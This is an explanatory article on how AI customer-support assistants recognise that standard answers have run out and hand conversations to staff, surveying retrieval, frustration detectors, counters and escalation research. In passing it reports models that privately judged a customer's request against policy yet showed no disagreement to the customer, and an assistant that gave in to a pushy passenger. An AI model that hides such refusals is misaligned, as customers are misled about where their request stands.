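# When the Standard Answers Run Out: How AI Assistants Recognize It and Hand Over to a Person

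## How a support assistant answers, and where its answers end

A support assistant is software that answers customers' questions on a company's behalf, usually in a chat window and sometimes over the phone. The company, called the operator, deploys the assistant and sets its instructions. Many customer questions are routine, so the operator prepares standard answers, which are responses or procedures for common problems such as returning a pair of shoes or dealing with a bill that looks wrong. These answers usually work, but difficulty arises when a customer has already tried them and still has the problem.

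A small but growing minority of Canadian businesses use virtual agents or chatbots. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) found that 19.2% of businesses had used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the previous twelve months, and that 28.2% of those used virtual agents or chatbots. Together, these figures imply that about 5% of all businesses used them, up from about 3% a year earlier. The same calculation gives 14% for businesses with 100 or more employees. The share with a support assistant is probably lower, because virtual agents and chatbots are also used for other purposes.

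A count of businesses is a poor guide to how often customers meet an AI assistant, since a bank and a barbershop each count once. In the United States, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. Finance is much further along. *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found AI customer support at 74% of the financial firms surveyed, including pilots. British phone customers may also have met an assistant already. The consumer group Which? names EE's AIMEE and Vodafone's tobi as examples.

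### From scripts to language models

Automated support is older than language models. Phone menus ("press 2 for deliveries") are known in the trade as interactive voice response, or IVR, and a rule-based chatbot is more or less a phone menu in writing. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a bot that began as a rule-based chatbot. It matched the customer's words against patterns and categories, and each match led further down one branch of a tree. At the end of the branch, the bot either fetched the customer's records or sent a prewritten reply. Adding a procedure meant maintaining the connections between branches by hand. An intermediate version used a language model to sort the requests but kept the fixed paths.

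The company then stopped using the tree. In the newer design, a language model receives the rules and a list of tools together. It picks a tool, reads the result, and decides whether to use another tool or finish, so no one has to specify the sequence of steps in advance.

That gain has a drawback that is easy to miss. When no branch of a script matches, the bot has nothing left to send, so it is obvious that its answers have run out. But a language model can always produce another fluent reply, even when it has nothing useful left to offer.

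Human support workers can follow scripts too, so reaching a person does not by itself get a customer off the script. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied customer service at Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese marketplace, where some 38,000 workers handled up to a million chats a day at peak times. Before the company brought in a language model, a rule-based chatbot sorted incoming problems and passed those it could not resolve to workers, who followed their own decision trees with predefined responses for common situations. In August 2024 Alibaba tried out a system in which a language model ran the standardized chats, then under a tenth of the total, while a worker supervised each one. The written procedures still applied whether the model or the worker finished the chat.

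### What happens when a customer writes in

Suppose a customer of an online shop checks the tracking page and sees that the carrier lists a parcel as delivered, but it hasn't arrived. The customer writes to the shop's assistant, which combines a language model, the operator's instructions, a store of help articles, a set of actions it can take, and a way to transfer the conversation to staff.

The language model reads the message and writes the reply. It is a general-purpose program that learned to produce text from a very large body of writing. It contains no reliable information about this shop, so the operator has to supply that information.

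Some of it goes into the instructions, which the model receives along with the customer's message. These can be a page of plain prose or something close to a program. *Beyond IVR* (2026) describes a program-like format in which each piece of a procedure has a short description, a list of steps, and the tools those steps require. Each tool has a condition, written as a logical expression, that defines when the assistant may use it, and specifies the details the assistant must collect first. For the missing parcel, the shop might write that the assistant may refund an order only if the carrier has confirmed the loss, and that it needs the order number before it checks.

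Most of the shop's knowledge is in the help articles, and there are usually too many to give the assistant at once. The assistant therefore searches them for each message, which engineers call retrieval. In *Evidence-in-the-Loop*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in unusual detail how this works in a live system that their team in Shenzhen built.

When a message arrives, the software trims the earlier conversation to a fixed number of turns and characters. A language model sorts the message into one of seven topics and rewrites it as a search query. Two branches of the program then run in parallel. One searches the help articles by shared keywords and by closeness in meaning. The other reads the customer facts it has permission to read and checks them against the company's rules. Both branches add to a single list of candidates. The language model goes through the list and then answers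 from an article, asks the customer for a missing detail, or hands the conversation to a person.

Wu and colleagues used 309 past questions to measure how often each stage found the right article. The search placed it in the top fifty results 97% of the time, but in first place only 42% of the time. A second model, used only to re-sort the fifty, raised that to 56%. The language model then read the top twenty and picked correctly in 81% of cases. Reviewers later judged samples of live conversations and passed 89.5% of those from the full workflow, compared with 79% of those from an older design that relied on article search alone.

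These numbers are respectable, but each of the 309 questions had a right article. The test measures how well the system finds an answer that exists, so it doesn't cover customers who have exhausted the available answers. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they had not yet labeled their data fully enough to measure whether the system chose correctly between answering, asking and handing off.

To let an assistant do more than give information, operators also connect it to tools that look up an order, change an address or issue a refund. Deciding which action the rules permit can require a lot of reading. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a fictional bank that has 698 internal documents. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the assistant to freeze a bank card, but the bank's policies, read together with the card's transaction history, require the assistant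 to cancel it instead. The average task draws on nearly 19 documents and takes more than nine uses of a tool.

The best model that Shi and colleagues tried completed about a quarter of the tasks on its first attempt. When they supplied the right documents, so that no model had to search, the best score was still only about 40%. Stronger models have come out since, so these percentages are surely out of date. The failures that remained without the search are more instructive, because they mean that finding the right page and applying it correctly are separate skills. An assistant can therefore run out of answers either because the shop has none left or because the assistant has misread one that would have worked.

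Escalation is the decision to bring a person into the conversation. The handoff is the transfer that follows, including whatever the person taking over learns about the case. It helps to distinguish the two because an assistant can be right to escalate but handle the transfer badly, for example by putting the customer in a queue where the next person asks for the order number again.

Operators trigger escalation in different ways. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that handles queries by itself and falls back on human agents when its confidence is low. In the Shenzhen system, the model can propose a handoff, but ordinary program code counts clarifying questions and handoff requests and applies fixed rules to decide. The counts restart when the topic changes. Alibaba used a monitoring algorithm that escalated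 a chat when the problem exceeded the system's abilities or the customer showed frustration. The supervising worker could also step in at any time.

### The missing parcel

On that first Monday, the shop's assistant finds the article on parcels that the carrier lists as delivered and passes on the three standard answers: ask the neighbors, wait 48 hours in case the driver scanned the parcel too early, and file a web form if it still hasn't turned up. This is good advice, because some parcels really are with a neighbor.

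The customer asks the neighbors that evening, waits until Wednesday night, and files the form on Thursday morning. An automatic receipt arrives, but no other reply. The following Tuesday the customer writes in again: "My parcel still hasn't come. I've asked the neighbors, I've waited, and I filled in your form last Thursday."

The assistant replies: "I'm sorry to hear your parcel hasn't arrived! Please check with your neighbors and allow 48 hours from the delivery scan. If it still hasn't turned up, you can fill in our missing-parcel form."

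That reply is accurate, but it answers the message from the Monday before. Customers who complain of going round in circles with a chatbot have usually received a reply like it, and the process described above can easily produce one. Article search ranks articles by how well they match the message. The latest message mentions the neighbors, the wait and the form, so it matches the article on those topics even better than the first message did. Listing everything that has failed therefore makes the customer more likely to get the same answer again.

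Quite possibly, none of the triggers for escalation would have caught this. Confidence is high if it depends on how well the article fits. The assistant has asked no clarifying questions and the customer has not asked for a person, so a trigger that counts either would not fire. Nor would a frustration detector, because the customer is polite. A monitor for unresolved problems might catch it if it treats a second message about the same parcel as evidence that the first answer failed.

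The Taobao data covers 680,676 chats, most of which people handled without AI. Wang and colleagues report that 43% of all the chats led to another contact about the same issue within seven days.

Here is a better reply: "You've asked the neighbors and waited well past 48 hours, and I can see your form reached us on Thursday. I'm sorry nobody has answered it yet. You don't need to try anything else. I can't approve a refund while the carrier lists the parcel as delivered, but our deliveries team can. I'm sending them this conversation and your form, so you won't have to explain it again. They will email you by noon tomorrow."

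To write this, the assistant needs one lookup, to confirm that the form exists and that no one has replied, and one transfer. The operator's deliveries team must also actually answer by noon. If it doesn't, the promise is worse than the loop, because the customer stops looking for help elsewhere.

Even so, the second reply is better only under certain assumptions about the shop. If the shop's rules let the assistant send a replacement without asking anyone, the transfer wastes a worker's time and delays the customer by a day. Or the team may have answered the form on Friday with a request for a signature, in an email that went to the customer's spam folder. In that case, one standard answer is still unfinished, and the assistant can help most by pointing to the email. The customer's message would be the same in all of these situations.

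The case therefore raises four questions, and they come up for banks and phone companies as much as for shops:

1. Are the standard answers exhausted? That is, has the customer properly tried every one that fits, or has something ruled it out?
2. If they are, or if the assistant cannot tell, should it hand the conversation over, given that staff time is limited and that some cases would have come right with one more attempt?
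3. How should the handoff go, so that the person who takes over can start from Tuesday's message instead of Monday's?
4. How can the operator find out afterwards whether the choice was right?

The last of these is harder than it looks. If the customer reads the first reply, gives up and closes the window, no worker has spent time on the case and no complaint has arrived. An operator that counts every conversation that ends without a handover to a person as a success will score the first reply above the second.

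## What it means to have exhausted the standard answers

Customers have exhausted the standard answers when they have properly tried every one that fits their situation, or when something has ruled out those they haven't tried. The terms "fits", "properly tried" and "ruled out" all need explaining.

A standard answer fits if the operator wrote it for the kind of problem the customer has. The assistant can misjudge whether an answer fits. For the missing parcel, asking the neighbors, waiting 48 hours and filling in the form all fit. The shop's article on damaged goods doesn't, so the customer doesn't need to have tried it.

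A customer has properly tried an answer when they have carried it out as intended, given it time to work, and found that the problem is still there. If the answer is to wait 48 hours, a customer who writes back after 12 has not yet tried it. A fact rules out an answer if it means that the answer can't work in this case or that this customer can't carry it out. For example, living two miles from the nearest house rules out asking the neighbors.

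Whether the standard answers have run out depends on what the operator has prepared. If a shop writes a new procedure in April, a customer who had tried every standard answer in March may have another to try.

The number of failed attempts doesn't show whether an assistant has exhausted the standard answers, because one it hasn't tried may still work. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test in which a language model plays the customer, includes a support conversation about a phone with no service. The customer turns airplane mode off, but there is still no signal. The next check shows that the phone isn't recognizing its SIM card, so the customer takes the card out and puts it back, and the signal returns.

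Raising the limit doesn't fix this. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) describes an assistant that had learned from earlier cases to transfer customers after three attempts. One customer then found the instructions too technical and asked exactly which buttons to press to check data roaming. The assistant counted more than three attempts and tried to transfer the case, although the customer had not yet managed to carry out the step and was asking for it in plainer words.

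### Five conditions that resemble exhaustion

Frustration is the state most easily confused with having exhausted the standard answers. Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues (2024), in *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!*, use a psychological definition of frustration as the emotional state that results when an obstacle prevents someone from satisfying a need. The obstacle can be the assistant's own mistake. In an example from the booking system they studied, a user can only come after 6 p.m. because of work, but the system misses this and offers the next free slot. That user has good reason to be frustrated, even though a suitable evening slot may be available. But some users in the same data turned down one slot after another without any sign of frustration, and a user like that can run out of slots and still be pleasant.

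A customer may ask for a person in the first message, before trying anything. That may be reason enough to hand over, but it doesn't show that the standard answers have run out. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study unconnected with the Shenzhen system, tests how assistants cope when a customer confidently proposes the wrong remedy. In one conversation, a passenger wants compensation for a completed flight and believes that an upgrade to business class will solve everything. The assistant explains that the airline can't refund completed travel. The passenger asks whether the assistant is calling them a liar and demands a supervisor, and the assistant gives in and transfers them. Wu and colleagues call that transfer unhelpful. They are right under the airline's written policy, but at a real airline it would depend on how much discretion a supervisor has.

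An unclear question can produce a run of failed answers that looks like exhaustion. Suppose a customer writes "my order never came" about a gift card that the shop sends by email. The assistant assumes the order was a parcel and suggests asking the neighbors, waiting longer and filling in a form. None of these help, but the assistant still hasn't tried the standard answer that fits the problem, which is to send the email again.

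Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, treat this as a problem of finding the earlier interpretation that was wrong. In their example, a traveler says "Not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records the opposite, so every flight it can then offer is wrong. When the traveler rejects one, their method, Loci, estimates a probability for each flight the traveler might want. It then scores each earlier interpretation by the total probability of the flights that interpretation excluded. If evening flights now have 70% of the probability, the interpretation "before 6 p.m." scores 0.7. The assistant carries on as before if the score is low, asks the traveler to confirm the point if it is middling, and drops the interpretation without asking if it is high.

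In free-form conversations across four domains, this cut the extra turns needed to recover by 46% to 79% compared with the strongest alternative that Morosini and colleagues tested. Their setup assumed that a check always gives the right result, which is optimistic for customer support. Even so, when a user rejects an answer, the assistant has reason to check the question before deciding whether the standard answers have run out.

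Some problems are outside the assistant's scope from the start. If a customer reports that the delivery van has knocked down their gatepost, the shop may have no standard answer at all. The definition of exhaustion literally covers this case, since a customer with no fitting answers has trivially tried all of them. It is better to require that at least one answer fit to begin with. The assistant should transfer the gatepost complaint at the first message because there is nothing to try, whereas it has to establish that a customer has exhausted the standard answers.

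Finally, the assistant may understand the problem and know the remedy but lack the authority to apply it, as with a refund above its spending limit. Someone else then has to carry it out. The two conditions often occur together. In the case of the missing parcel, the three answers have failed and only the deliveries team can approve a refund.

Whether an assistant has exhausted the standard answers is a separate question from whether it is allowed to hand over to a person. *The Instruction Gap* (2026) reproduces instructions for a tech support chatbot that forbid it to recommend contacting support or an agent, and that include the line "You are the support." A customer of that chatbot can still run out of answers, but the chatbot isn't allowed to refer them to a person.

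### Hard cases

A customer on their third contact may calmly list every step they have tried. If the list covers every answer that fits, the standard answers are exhausted, however calm the customer sounds. The assistant may still treat the contact as a first one. Robinson (2009), in *Soliciting patients' presenting concerns*, studied 182 recordings of visits to doctors and found that a doctor's opening question shows whether the doctor takes the problem to be new. Doctors ask "What can I do for you today?" when they take it to be new, and "How is it?" when they take it to be something they have already discussed with the patient. In the 77 visits about new problems, the doctors never opened with a follow-up question. If an assistant greets everyone with "How can I help you today?", a customer on a third contact has reason to conclude that they are starting over.

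Customers this thorough are probably uncommon. Shaw and Kitzinger (2007), in *Memory in Interaction*, analyzed 80 calls to a British home birth helpline, 31 of them repeat calls. The repeat callers knew from the start that they had called before, but the call taker did not, so they tended to open by mentioning when they had last called and what it was about. After that they avoided telling her things again as if for the first time, and marked anything they did repeat with a phrase like "I think I told you". For the same reason, a customer who assumes that the assistant has the history may write only "still not working", so the assistant can't judge from the length of the message how much they have tried.

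An angry customer who makes first contact about a forgotten password has not exhausted the standard answers. They haven't used the reset link, so the assistant should send it. But the assistant shouldn't be too sure of this, because the customer may have tried to fix the problem before making contact. *Toward Continual Learning for Conversational Agents* (2017) includes a support chat with someone who can't get into a laptop and has already changed their account password. The support worker asks whether the laptop uses a local account or a Microsoft account. The answer affects whether the reset could have worked, because a new online password won't open a laptop that uses a local account. The customer isn't sure, and the worker passes the case to phone support.

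A customer who says "I've tried everything" but has skipped a step hasn't exhausted the standard answers, however sincere they are. "Everything" is too vague to compare with the answers that fit the problem, so the assistant can ask about the one that the customer's account leaves out. It will usually learn more by asking for something the customer can see, such as the color of the light on the router, than by asking "Did you restart it?", which can sound like an accusation and is easy to answer with a yes.

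A harder case arises when the assistant has correctly told a customer that no refund is due, and the customer wants an exception that only staff can grant. If the customer wanted to know whether the rules entitle them to a refund, a standard answer has settled the question. If they want someone to set the rules aside, no standard answer ever fit, and the assistant lacks the authority to make an exception. Neither situation counts as exhausting the standard answers, so the case for a handover depends on whether staff actually grant exceptions and whether this customer has given a reason for one, such as a hospital stay that made them miss the return deadline. The airline passenger in XYEval gave no such reason and only kept insisting.

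The assistant also has to make its refusal clear to the customer. In XYEval's support conversations, the models recognized in their private reasoning that the customer's suggestion was flawed or against policy 92% of the time on average. But for the three Gemini models that Wu and colleagues examined on this point, 23% to 34% of the conversations with such a recognition contained no disagreement visible to the customer. A customer who keeps asking for a refund may therefore not have been told that the request was refused.

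The last case is a customer whose failed attempts happened by phone last week and are not in the transcript. If those attempts covered every answer that fits, the customer has exhausted the answers, because exhaustion depends on what they have tried, not on where the operator recorded it. The assistant may be able to find out what they tried. *The Home Network as a Socio-Technical System* (Poole, Edwards and Jarvis, 2009) analyzes 21 calls to a router maker's support line, where a case number let a technician look up what the previous technician had recorded.

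Without such a record, the assistant can accept the customer's account provisionally and check what it can. It shouldn't pretend to remember the call. The call taker in Shaw and Kitzinger's study claimed to remember every repeat caller. In one call, the caller relied on that claim, and about 15 minutes later it emerged that she had forgotten the main issue.

### The argument for handing over

Suppose that the answers do appear to have run out. The argument for bringing in a person then goes as follows:

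1. Another standard answer is unlikely to solve the problem.
2. Offering one anyway costs the customer something.
3. A person can do more for the customer than the assistant can.
4. So the assistant should hand the conversation over.

Strictly, the conclusion needs a fourth premise, that the likely benefit is worth the staff time. Weighing the two is only worthwhile if the first three premises hold.

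If a customer really has exhausted the standard answers, the first premise is true almost by definition, because anything else the assistant could send is either something they have properly tried or something that doesn't fit their problem. It is harder to establish that a particular customer has exhausted them, since the assistant often has only their word for it and people misreport what they did.

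People can believe in good faith that they have followed standard advice when they haven't. In *Am I Just Dumb?*, van Harten, Hernández Gañán and colleagues (2026) gave 28 people in the Netherlands government security advice that included changing a device's default password. Each person tried to do this on three of six popular smart devices, for 84 attempts in all. In 50 attempts, the participant reached the password for an online account instead of a device password. In 49 of those 50, the participant concluded that they had followed the advice, and in the other the participant was unsure. The researchers had found no password of the kind described on any of the six devices, and they had warned everyone that a setting might not apply, but nobody concluded that it didn't.

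The study shows that a sincere "yes, I did that" can be false, and that customers can't always tell whether an answer fits. It doesn't show that 98% of support customers get their steps wrong, because the conditions were unusually hard. The advice described something that the devices apparently didn't have, and the account password was often the nearest match.

The objection is a better reason to check what the customer did than to repeat the instruction. A participant who received the same card a second time would presumably have gone to the same wrong password. Asking which screen they changed it on would help more, because the reply would show which password it was. Sometimes the assistant can check without asking, as in the case of the missing parcel, where it can look up the form.

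The second premise is that another standard answer burdens the customer, and the burden is more than a few lost minutes. van Harten and colleagues report that their participants blamed themselves for the difficulty, not the advice or the device. *Loops and hurdles*, a study of access to British family doctors, quotes a patient who met a phone queue of nine people, eventually gave up and "just put up with it". That patient was waiting for a person, not getting repeated standard answers from a chatbot, but the example shows how extra effort can make people stop seeking help while the problem remains. *Helping the Helper* (2026), which concerns technology support for older adults, instructed a language model to reply "I don't know" if it was less than 90% confident that a solution would work, because incorrect solutions would frustrate users.

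However, repeating a step sometimes works, and is then worth the trouble. A router that didn't recover after one restart may recover after a second. Human support staff also have decent reasons to go back over steps a caller has already taken. They usually can't see the equipment, and Poole and colleagues conclude that the people on both ends of a support call need help reaching a shared understanding of the problem. Users don't necessarily resent the extra talk, either. Robles examined 18 visits to a university help desk and found that more dialogue about the technical problem seemed to go with higher satisfaction. With so few visits, this is weak evidence, and it doesn't show whether the talk caused the satisfaction, but it counts a little against the idea that everyone wants the shortest possible conversation.

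But discussing the problem is different from repeating an instruction. Repeating one makes sense when the assistant can say what will be different the second time, as in "Please leave the router unplugged for two full minutes this time, because a quick restart may not clear the fault." The customer arguably hadn't tried that step properly, so the answer wasn't exhausted. One plain retry is also reasonable for an intermittent fault, because it can succeed with nothing changed. If the neighbors have already said they don't have a missing parcel, asking them again probably won't help.

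The third premise is the most likely to be false. The operator's staff may be able to approve a refund, open a system the assistant can't reach, or phone the depot. But they may instead have the same help articles as the assistant and no more authority. The Taobao workers had their own scripts. In the router study, a caller whose line dropped had to start again with a second technician. The laptop owner was talking to a person from the first message and still needed a transfer.

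This objection is right about many support desks, and the best reply is to make the premise about whoever will actually receive the case, rather than "a person" in general. The deliveries team can approve a refund for the missing parcel. A first-line worker with the same articles and limits as the assistant cannot, although that worker might notice something the assistant missed. The operator knows what each team can do and can include that in the assistant's instructions. If nobody on the staff can do more than the assistant, the argument for handing over fails even though the answers have run out, and a transfer would only put the customer in another queue.

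## Signals in the conversation that the answers have failed

An assistant can't directly observe that a customer has exhausted the standard answers, so it has to infer this from what the customer writes, what it has already sent, and what the operator has on record. Most detection research has instead focused on frustration, which annotators can judge from a transcript without knowing what answers the operator has prepared. A good frustration detector may miss the polite customer with the missing parcel, so a method's inputs matter as much as its accuracy.

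### Words and feelings

The crudest way to detect a user's frustration is to check messages against a list of words. In 2024 Telepathy Labs, a Zürich company whose software routes calls and books appointments, used a list made up mainly of profanity, insults and words for negative emotions. The software marked a conversation as frustrated when the user's latest message contained one of them. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues at the company compared this list with the alternatives then available.

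The researchers took 555 real conversations from one week. In 270, the software was negotiating an appointment time, and in 285 it was routing the caller to a department. Three in-house annotators judged whether each user was frustrated. The researchers didn't simply count hang-ups or requests for a person as frustration, because people hang up for other reasons and some frustrated users carry on.

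The three annotators had a Fleiss's kappa of 0.48, about halfway between chance agreement (0) and perfect agreement (1). They settled their disagreements afterwards, but the labels are debatable enough that a gap of two or three points between detectors means little.

A detector's precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, and its recall is the share of conversations with frustrated users that set off an alarm. The keyword list had a precision of 100% and a recall of 1%. Users were frustrated in about a third of the conversations, or roughly 180, and the list caught one or two of these.

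F1 combines precision and recall into a single score, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the frustrated and the unfrustrated conversations. The keyword list scored 0.41, almost all of it from correctly classifying calm users. It missed the frustrated users because they hardly ever swore. Users spoke about three words at a time, and their frustration showed mostly in the context and in having to repeat themselves.

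Sentiment classifiers, which label a text as positive or negative, can detect displeasure even when the user doesn't swear. The one in this study scored 0.65 when given only the user's last message, but 0.34 when given the whole conversation, which is worse than the keyword list. The score fell mainly because the software's own apologies were in the transcript, and the classifier counted "I'm sorry" as negative whoever said it. Classifiers trained to recognize particular emotions did no better, and they also reacted to "uh" and "ah".

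### The shape of the conversation

Dialogue breakdown detection looks for conversations that have stopped making progress, regardless of how the user feels. The version that Hernandez Caralt and colleagues tested computes ten features. Some compare each user message with the user's previous one, each reply with the previous reply, and each user message with the reply before it. The rest are lengths and the number of turns.

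The program compares messages in two ways. The first is the Jaccard index, the number of words two messages share divided by the number of different words in both. "I need an evening slot" and "I need a slot in the evening" share four words out of eight, so they score 0.5. The second compares numerical representations of meaning, and these two sentences would score close to 1. The program averages the comparisons over consecutive pairs, and a simple classifier learns how much weight to give each feature.

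This reached a macro-F1 of 0.71, higher than any of the sentiment or emotion classifiers. Its precision on frustrated users was 78%, but its recall was 46%, so it missed more than half of them.

These features are a better starting point than the customer's feelings for detecting that the assistant has run out of answers. If two consecutive replies are nearly identical, the assistant has offered nothing new, however the customer reacts. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2020) used a similar idea in *Time to Transfer* to predict handoffs turn by turn, treating repeated questions and answers as a source of dissatisfaction. In the case of the missing parcel, the assistant's second reply repeats almost all of the first, but it came eight days later, and software that compares messages only within one conversation would miss the repetition.

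Users also repeat themselves when nothing is wrong. Someone choosing an appointment may say "no" to five slots in a row because none of them suits, and every method in the study struggled with long negotiations like this. Many of the false alarms came from mistaking repeated refusals for frustration. A healthy negotiation differs from a stuck one in that each offer takes account of the earlier refusals. If a user who can only come after 6 p.m. turns down Tuesday at 6:30, then Wednesday at 6:30 is a sensible next offer, but Wednesday at 3:00 is not. The user might say "no" to either offer, so a detector has to read the offers as well as the replies.

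### A language model reads the transcript

A language model can look for frustration by reading both sides of a conversation. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues gave two models a description of frustration, a sentence or two about the kind of conversation, and the transcript. The description covered angry language, repeated requests, rejected suggestions and long conversations that leave the task undone. They also ran each model on the last user message alone, with and without two worked examples in the instructions.

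| Detector | Macro-F1, last message only | Macro-F1, whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment classifier | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Emotion classifier trained on service dialogues | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| General emotion classifier | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Breakdown features | not applicable | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o, two examples | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, no examples | 0.63 | 0.83 |
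| Llama 3.1 405B, two examples | 0.75 | 0.87 |

Given only the last message, GPT-4o without examples did barely better than the sentiment classifier. Adding the rest of the conversation raised its score by 19 points but lowered the classifiers' scores. This is good evidence that frustration in these calls lay more in the sequence of events than in any one remark. The models were still weak on conversations of up to three turns, which are too short to show much of a sequence.

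Classifiers with similar macro-F1 scores can behave quite differently. Without examples, GPT-4o caught 96% of the frustrated users, but about a quarter of its alarms were false. With two examples, 92% of its alarms were correct, but it caught only 66% of the frustrated users. An operator might reasonably choose between the two setups based on how many staff it has.

Both models are now outdated, and newer ones would presumably score higher on the same test. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) raises a different problem, that a model can agree with annotators without knowing what the user thinks. The study used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. The task was to tell from a user's next message whether the previous reply was one of those. Detectors were scored by the area under the precision-recall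 curve, which is roughly their average precision as they become more willing to flag replies. Random guessing would score 17.8%, the share of messages that followed a dissatisfying reply.

The best of twelve methods scored about 33%. GPT-5.1, given only the user's message, scored 26%. These results are only loosely comparable with those from Telepathy Labs, because the conversations were general ChatGPT ones and the detectors saw at most one earlier message. Even so, people often seem to be dissatisfied while showing little sign of it in what they type next.

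One method, which flags messages that look unusual compared with the rest, improved from 20% to 33% when it also used the user's previous message. In one example, a user asks for an Instagram bio for an Apple Watch shop, gets one, and replies only "SHORTER". That word is hard to interpret alone, but after a full request it suggests that the bio wasn't what the user wanted.

Short messages are normal in spoken support. In *Does the Voice Matter?*, Michael, Ellis and colleagues (2026) studied follow-up calls that an automated clinical agent made to eye patients. About 59% of patient turns were one or two words long. In the 30 labeled calls, annotators, who could hear the recordings, judged 39 one-word answers to be frustrated. Five language models working from the transcripts each flagged only three or four of those answers. Giving the models up to six earlier patient turns raised overall accuracy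 by about two points.

This may be compatible with the Telepathy Labs result, where context helped greatly. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues asked whether the user was frustrated at any point in the conversation, so evidence from anywhere in it counted, whereas Michael and colleagues asked about one particular "No". Repeated requests make it likely that the user was frustrated at some point in a call, but they don't show which answer expressed the frustration.

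Having the model listen to the voice does not reliably solve this problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro, told to attend to how the patient spoke, caught 23 of the 39 but wrongly flagged 77 of 278 other one-word answers. With a neutral instruction it caught 4. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash also caught 4, even when told to listen. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026) tested eight models on synthesized speech, and none reported mild frustration in the voice unless the words also expressed it.

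A monitor that needs strong evidence of failure will also tend to fire late. In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) had three language models rate how much each turn in failed customer support conversations had to do with the failure. Only 4.7% of turns rated highly, and the first of these came, on average, 73% of the way through the conversation. Wang and colleagues found at Taobao that by the time detected frustration triggered a handover, the people who took over were much less able to restore service quality.

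Baidya and colleagues use a small monitor that learns only from conversation outcomes, so nobody has to label individual turns. It combines evidence from the few turns that training has shown to matter with a running estimate that the conversation will fail, which rises early but is less accurate. It costs less than a thousandth as much per decision as asking a leading model after every turn. *Detect, Explain, Escalate* (2025) saves money differently, using a small model that watches the conversation and consults a large one when necessary. In that paper, "escalate" means calling the larger model, not a person.

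### Counters across turns

Unlike these methods, which all judge what someone said, a counter records how many times something has happened. In the Shenzhen system from the first section, the model can only propose a handoff. Wu and colleagues explain that ordinary code then updates a stored record from four inputs: the previous record, the model's proposal, the action the assistant took, and the current topic. A fixed rule applied to that record determines whether the proposal becomes a handoff.

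The division of labor between model and code protects against repeated clarifying questions. One more question can look reasonable at any given turn, so a model that evaluates each turn separately may produce six in a row. The counter prevents this because the code ends the questioning when a limit is reached. The word "agent" in one message also does not automatically bring in a person. Each operator sets the limits, and Wu and colleagues offer no evidence for particular values.

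The counter tracks only clarifying questions and requests for a handoff, so it would miss the customer with the missing parcel. It restarts when the topic changes, so that an old dispute about a password doesn't send a new question about fees to staff. But if the customer asks where the parcel is and then asks for a refund, the software may treat these as separate topics and restart the count, even though both requests concern the same parcel.

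A counter could track repeated actions instead. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) does this for software agents in simulated tasks, counting a step as repeated if the agent has already taken the same action in the same situation at least twice. Agents repeated steps in 44 of 134 household tasks and failed 30 of those 44. They repeated steps in 51 of 100 cooking tasks and failed 44 of those 51. Repetition is therefore a strong warning, but some agents that repeated steps still succeeded, so the paper treats it as a reason to call for help and not as proof of failure.

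### Finding the turn where it went wrong

None of these signals shows whether the answers have run out or the assistant misunderstood the question several turns ago. Loci, the October 2026 method from the previous section, is used to find the misunderstanding. It scores each earlier interpretation by the total probability of the user intentions that the interpretation ruled out.

Morosini and colleagues assume a reliability for each interpretation, say 90%. A possible intention gains weight for every recorded interpretation it agrees with and loses weight for every one it contradicts. If the assistant has recorded "before 6 p.m." and "direct" for a traveler, a flight that fits both has nine times the weight of a flight that fits only one, in the simplest version of the model.

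Suppose the traveler rejects an offer, leaving five flights that fit both conditions, three direct evening flights, and one afternoon flight with a stop. The first five have a weight of 9 each and the other four have a weight of 1 each, for a total of 49. The evening flights account for 3 of that, so "before 6 p.m." scores 3/49, or about 0.06, and the assistant should offer another flight. If the traveler has instead rejected the last flight that fit both conditions, only the other four remain. "Before 6 p.m." then scores 3/4, and the assistant should ask about that condition.

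A refusal is strong evidence that the answers have failed only once no suitable options remain. This calculation can detect that point in a long negotiation, which the frustration detectors could not.

In dialogues about tasks such as finding hotels, with errors inserted on purpose, Loci's first suspect was a real error 76% of the time, against 66% for the best alternative. In free-form conversations, Morosini and colleagues compared Loci with having the model that had held the conversation pick out its own likely mistakes. Recovery took 41% fewer extra turns with Loci. The model was small (Llama 3.1 8B), and a stronger one might be better at finding its own mistakes, but the result is a reason to have something other than the assistant check its answers.

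The obvious alternative is to start over, but in the free-form conversations this added about 42 turns, compared with 8 for Loci. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) nevertheless recommends starting a new conversation when the current one goes badly, and carrying over everything the user has said. The restart that Morosini and colleagues tested kept only the fact that one guess had been wrong. This difference matters a great deal to a customer who has already explained a problem twice.

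Loci assumes that the user wants one fixed thing and that it is on a known list. The second assumption is false for a customer who has exhausted the standard answers, since nothing on the shop's list will work. The probabilities must still add up to one, so once every fitting answer has failed, the method has to treat some earlier interpretation as wrong, even if the assistant understood the customer correctly. The assistant can check its understanding by asking the customer to confirm the details. If the customer confirms that the order was a parcel, that it went to the right address, and that the tracking page shows "delivered", the assistant has understood the problem and the standard answers have failed.

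### What points to exhaustion instead of anger

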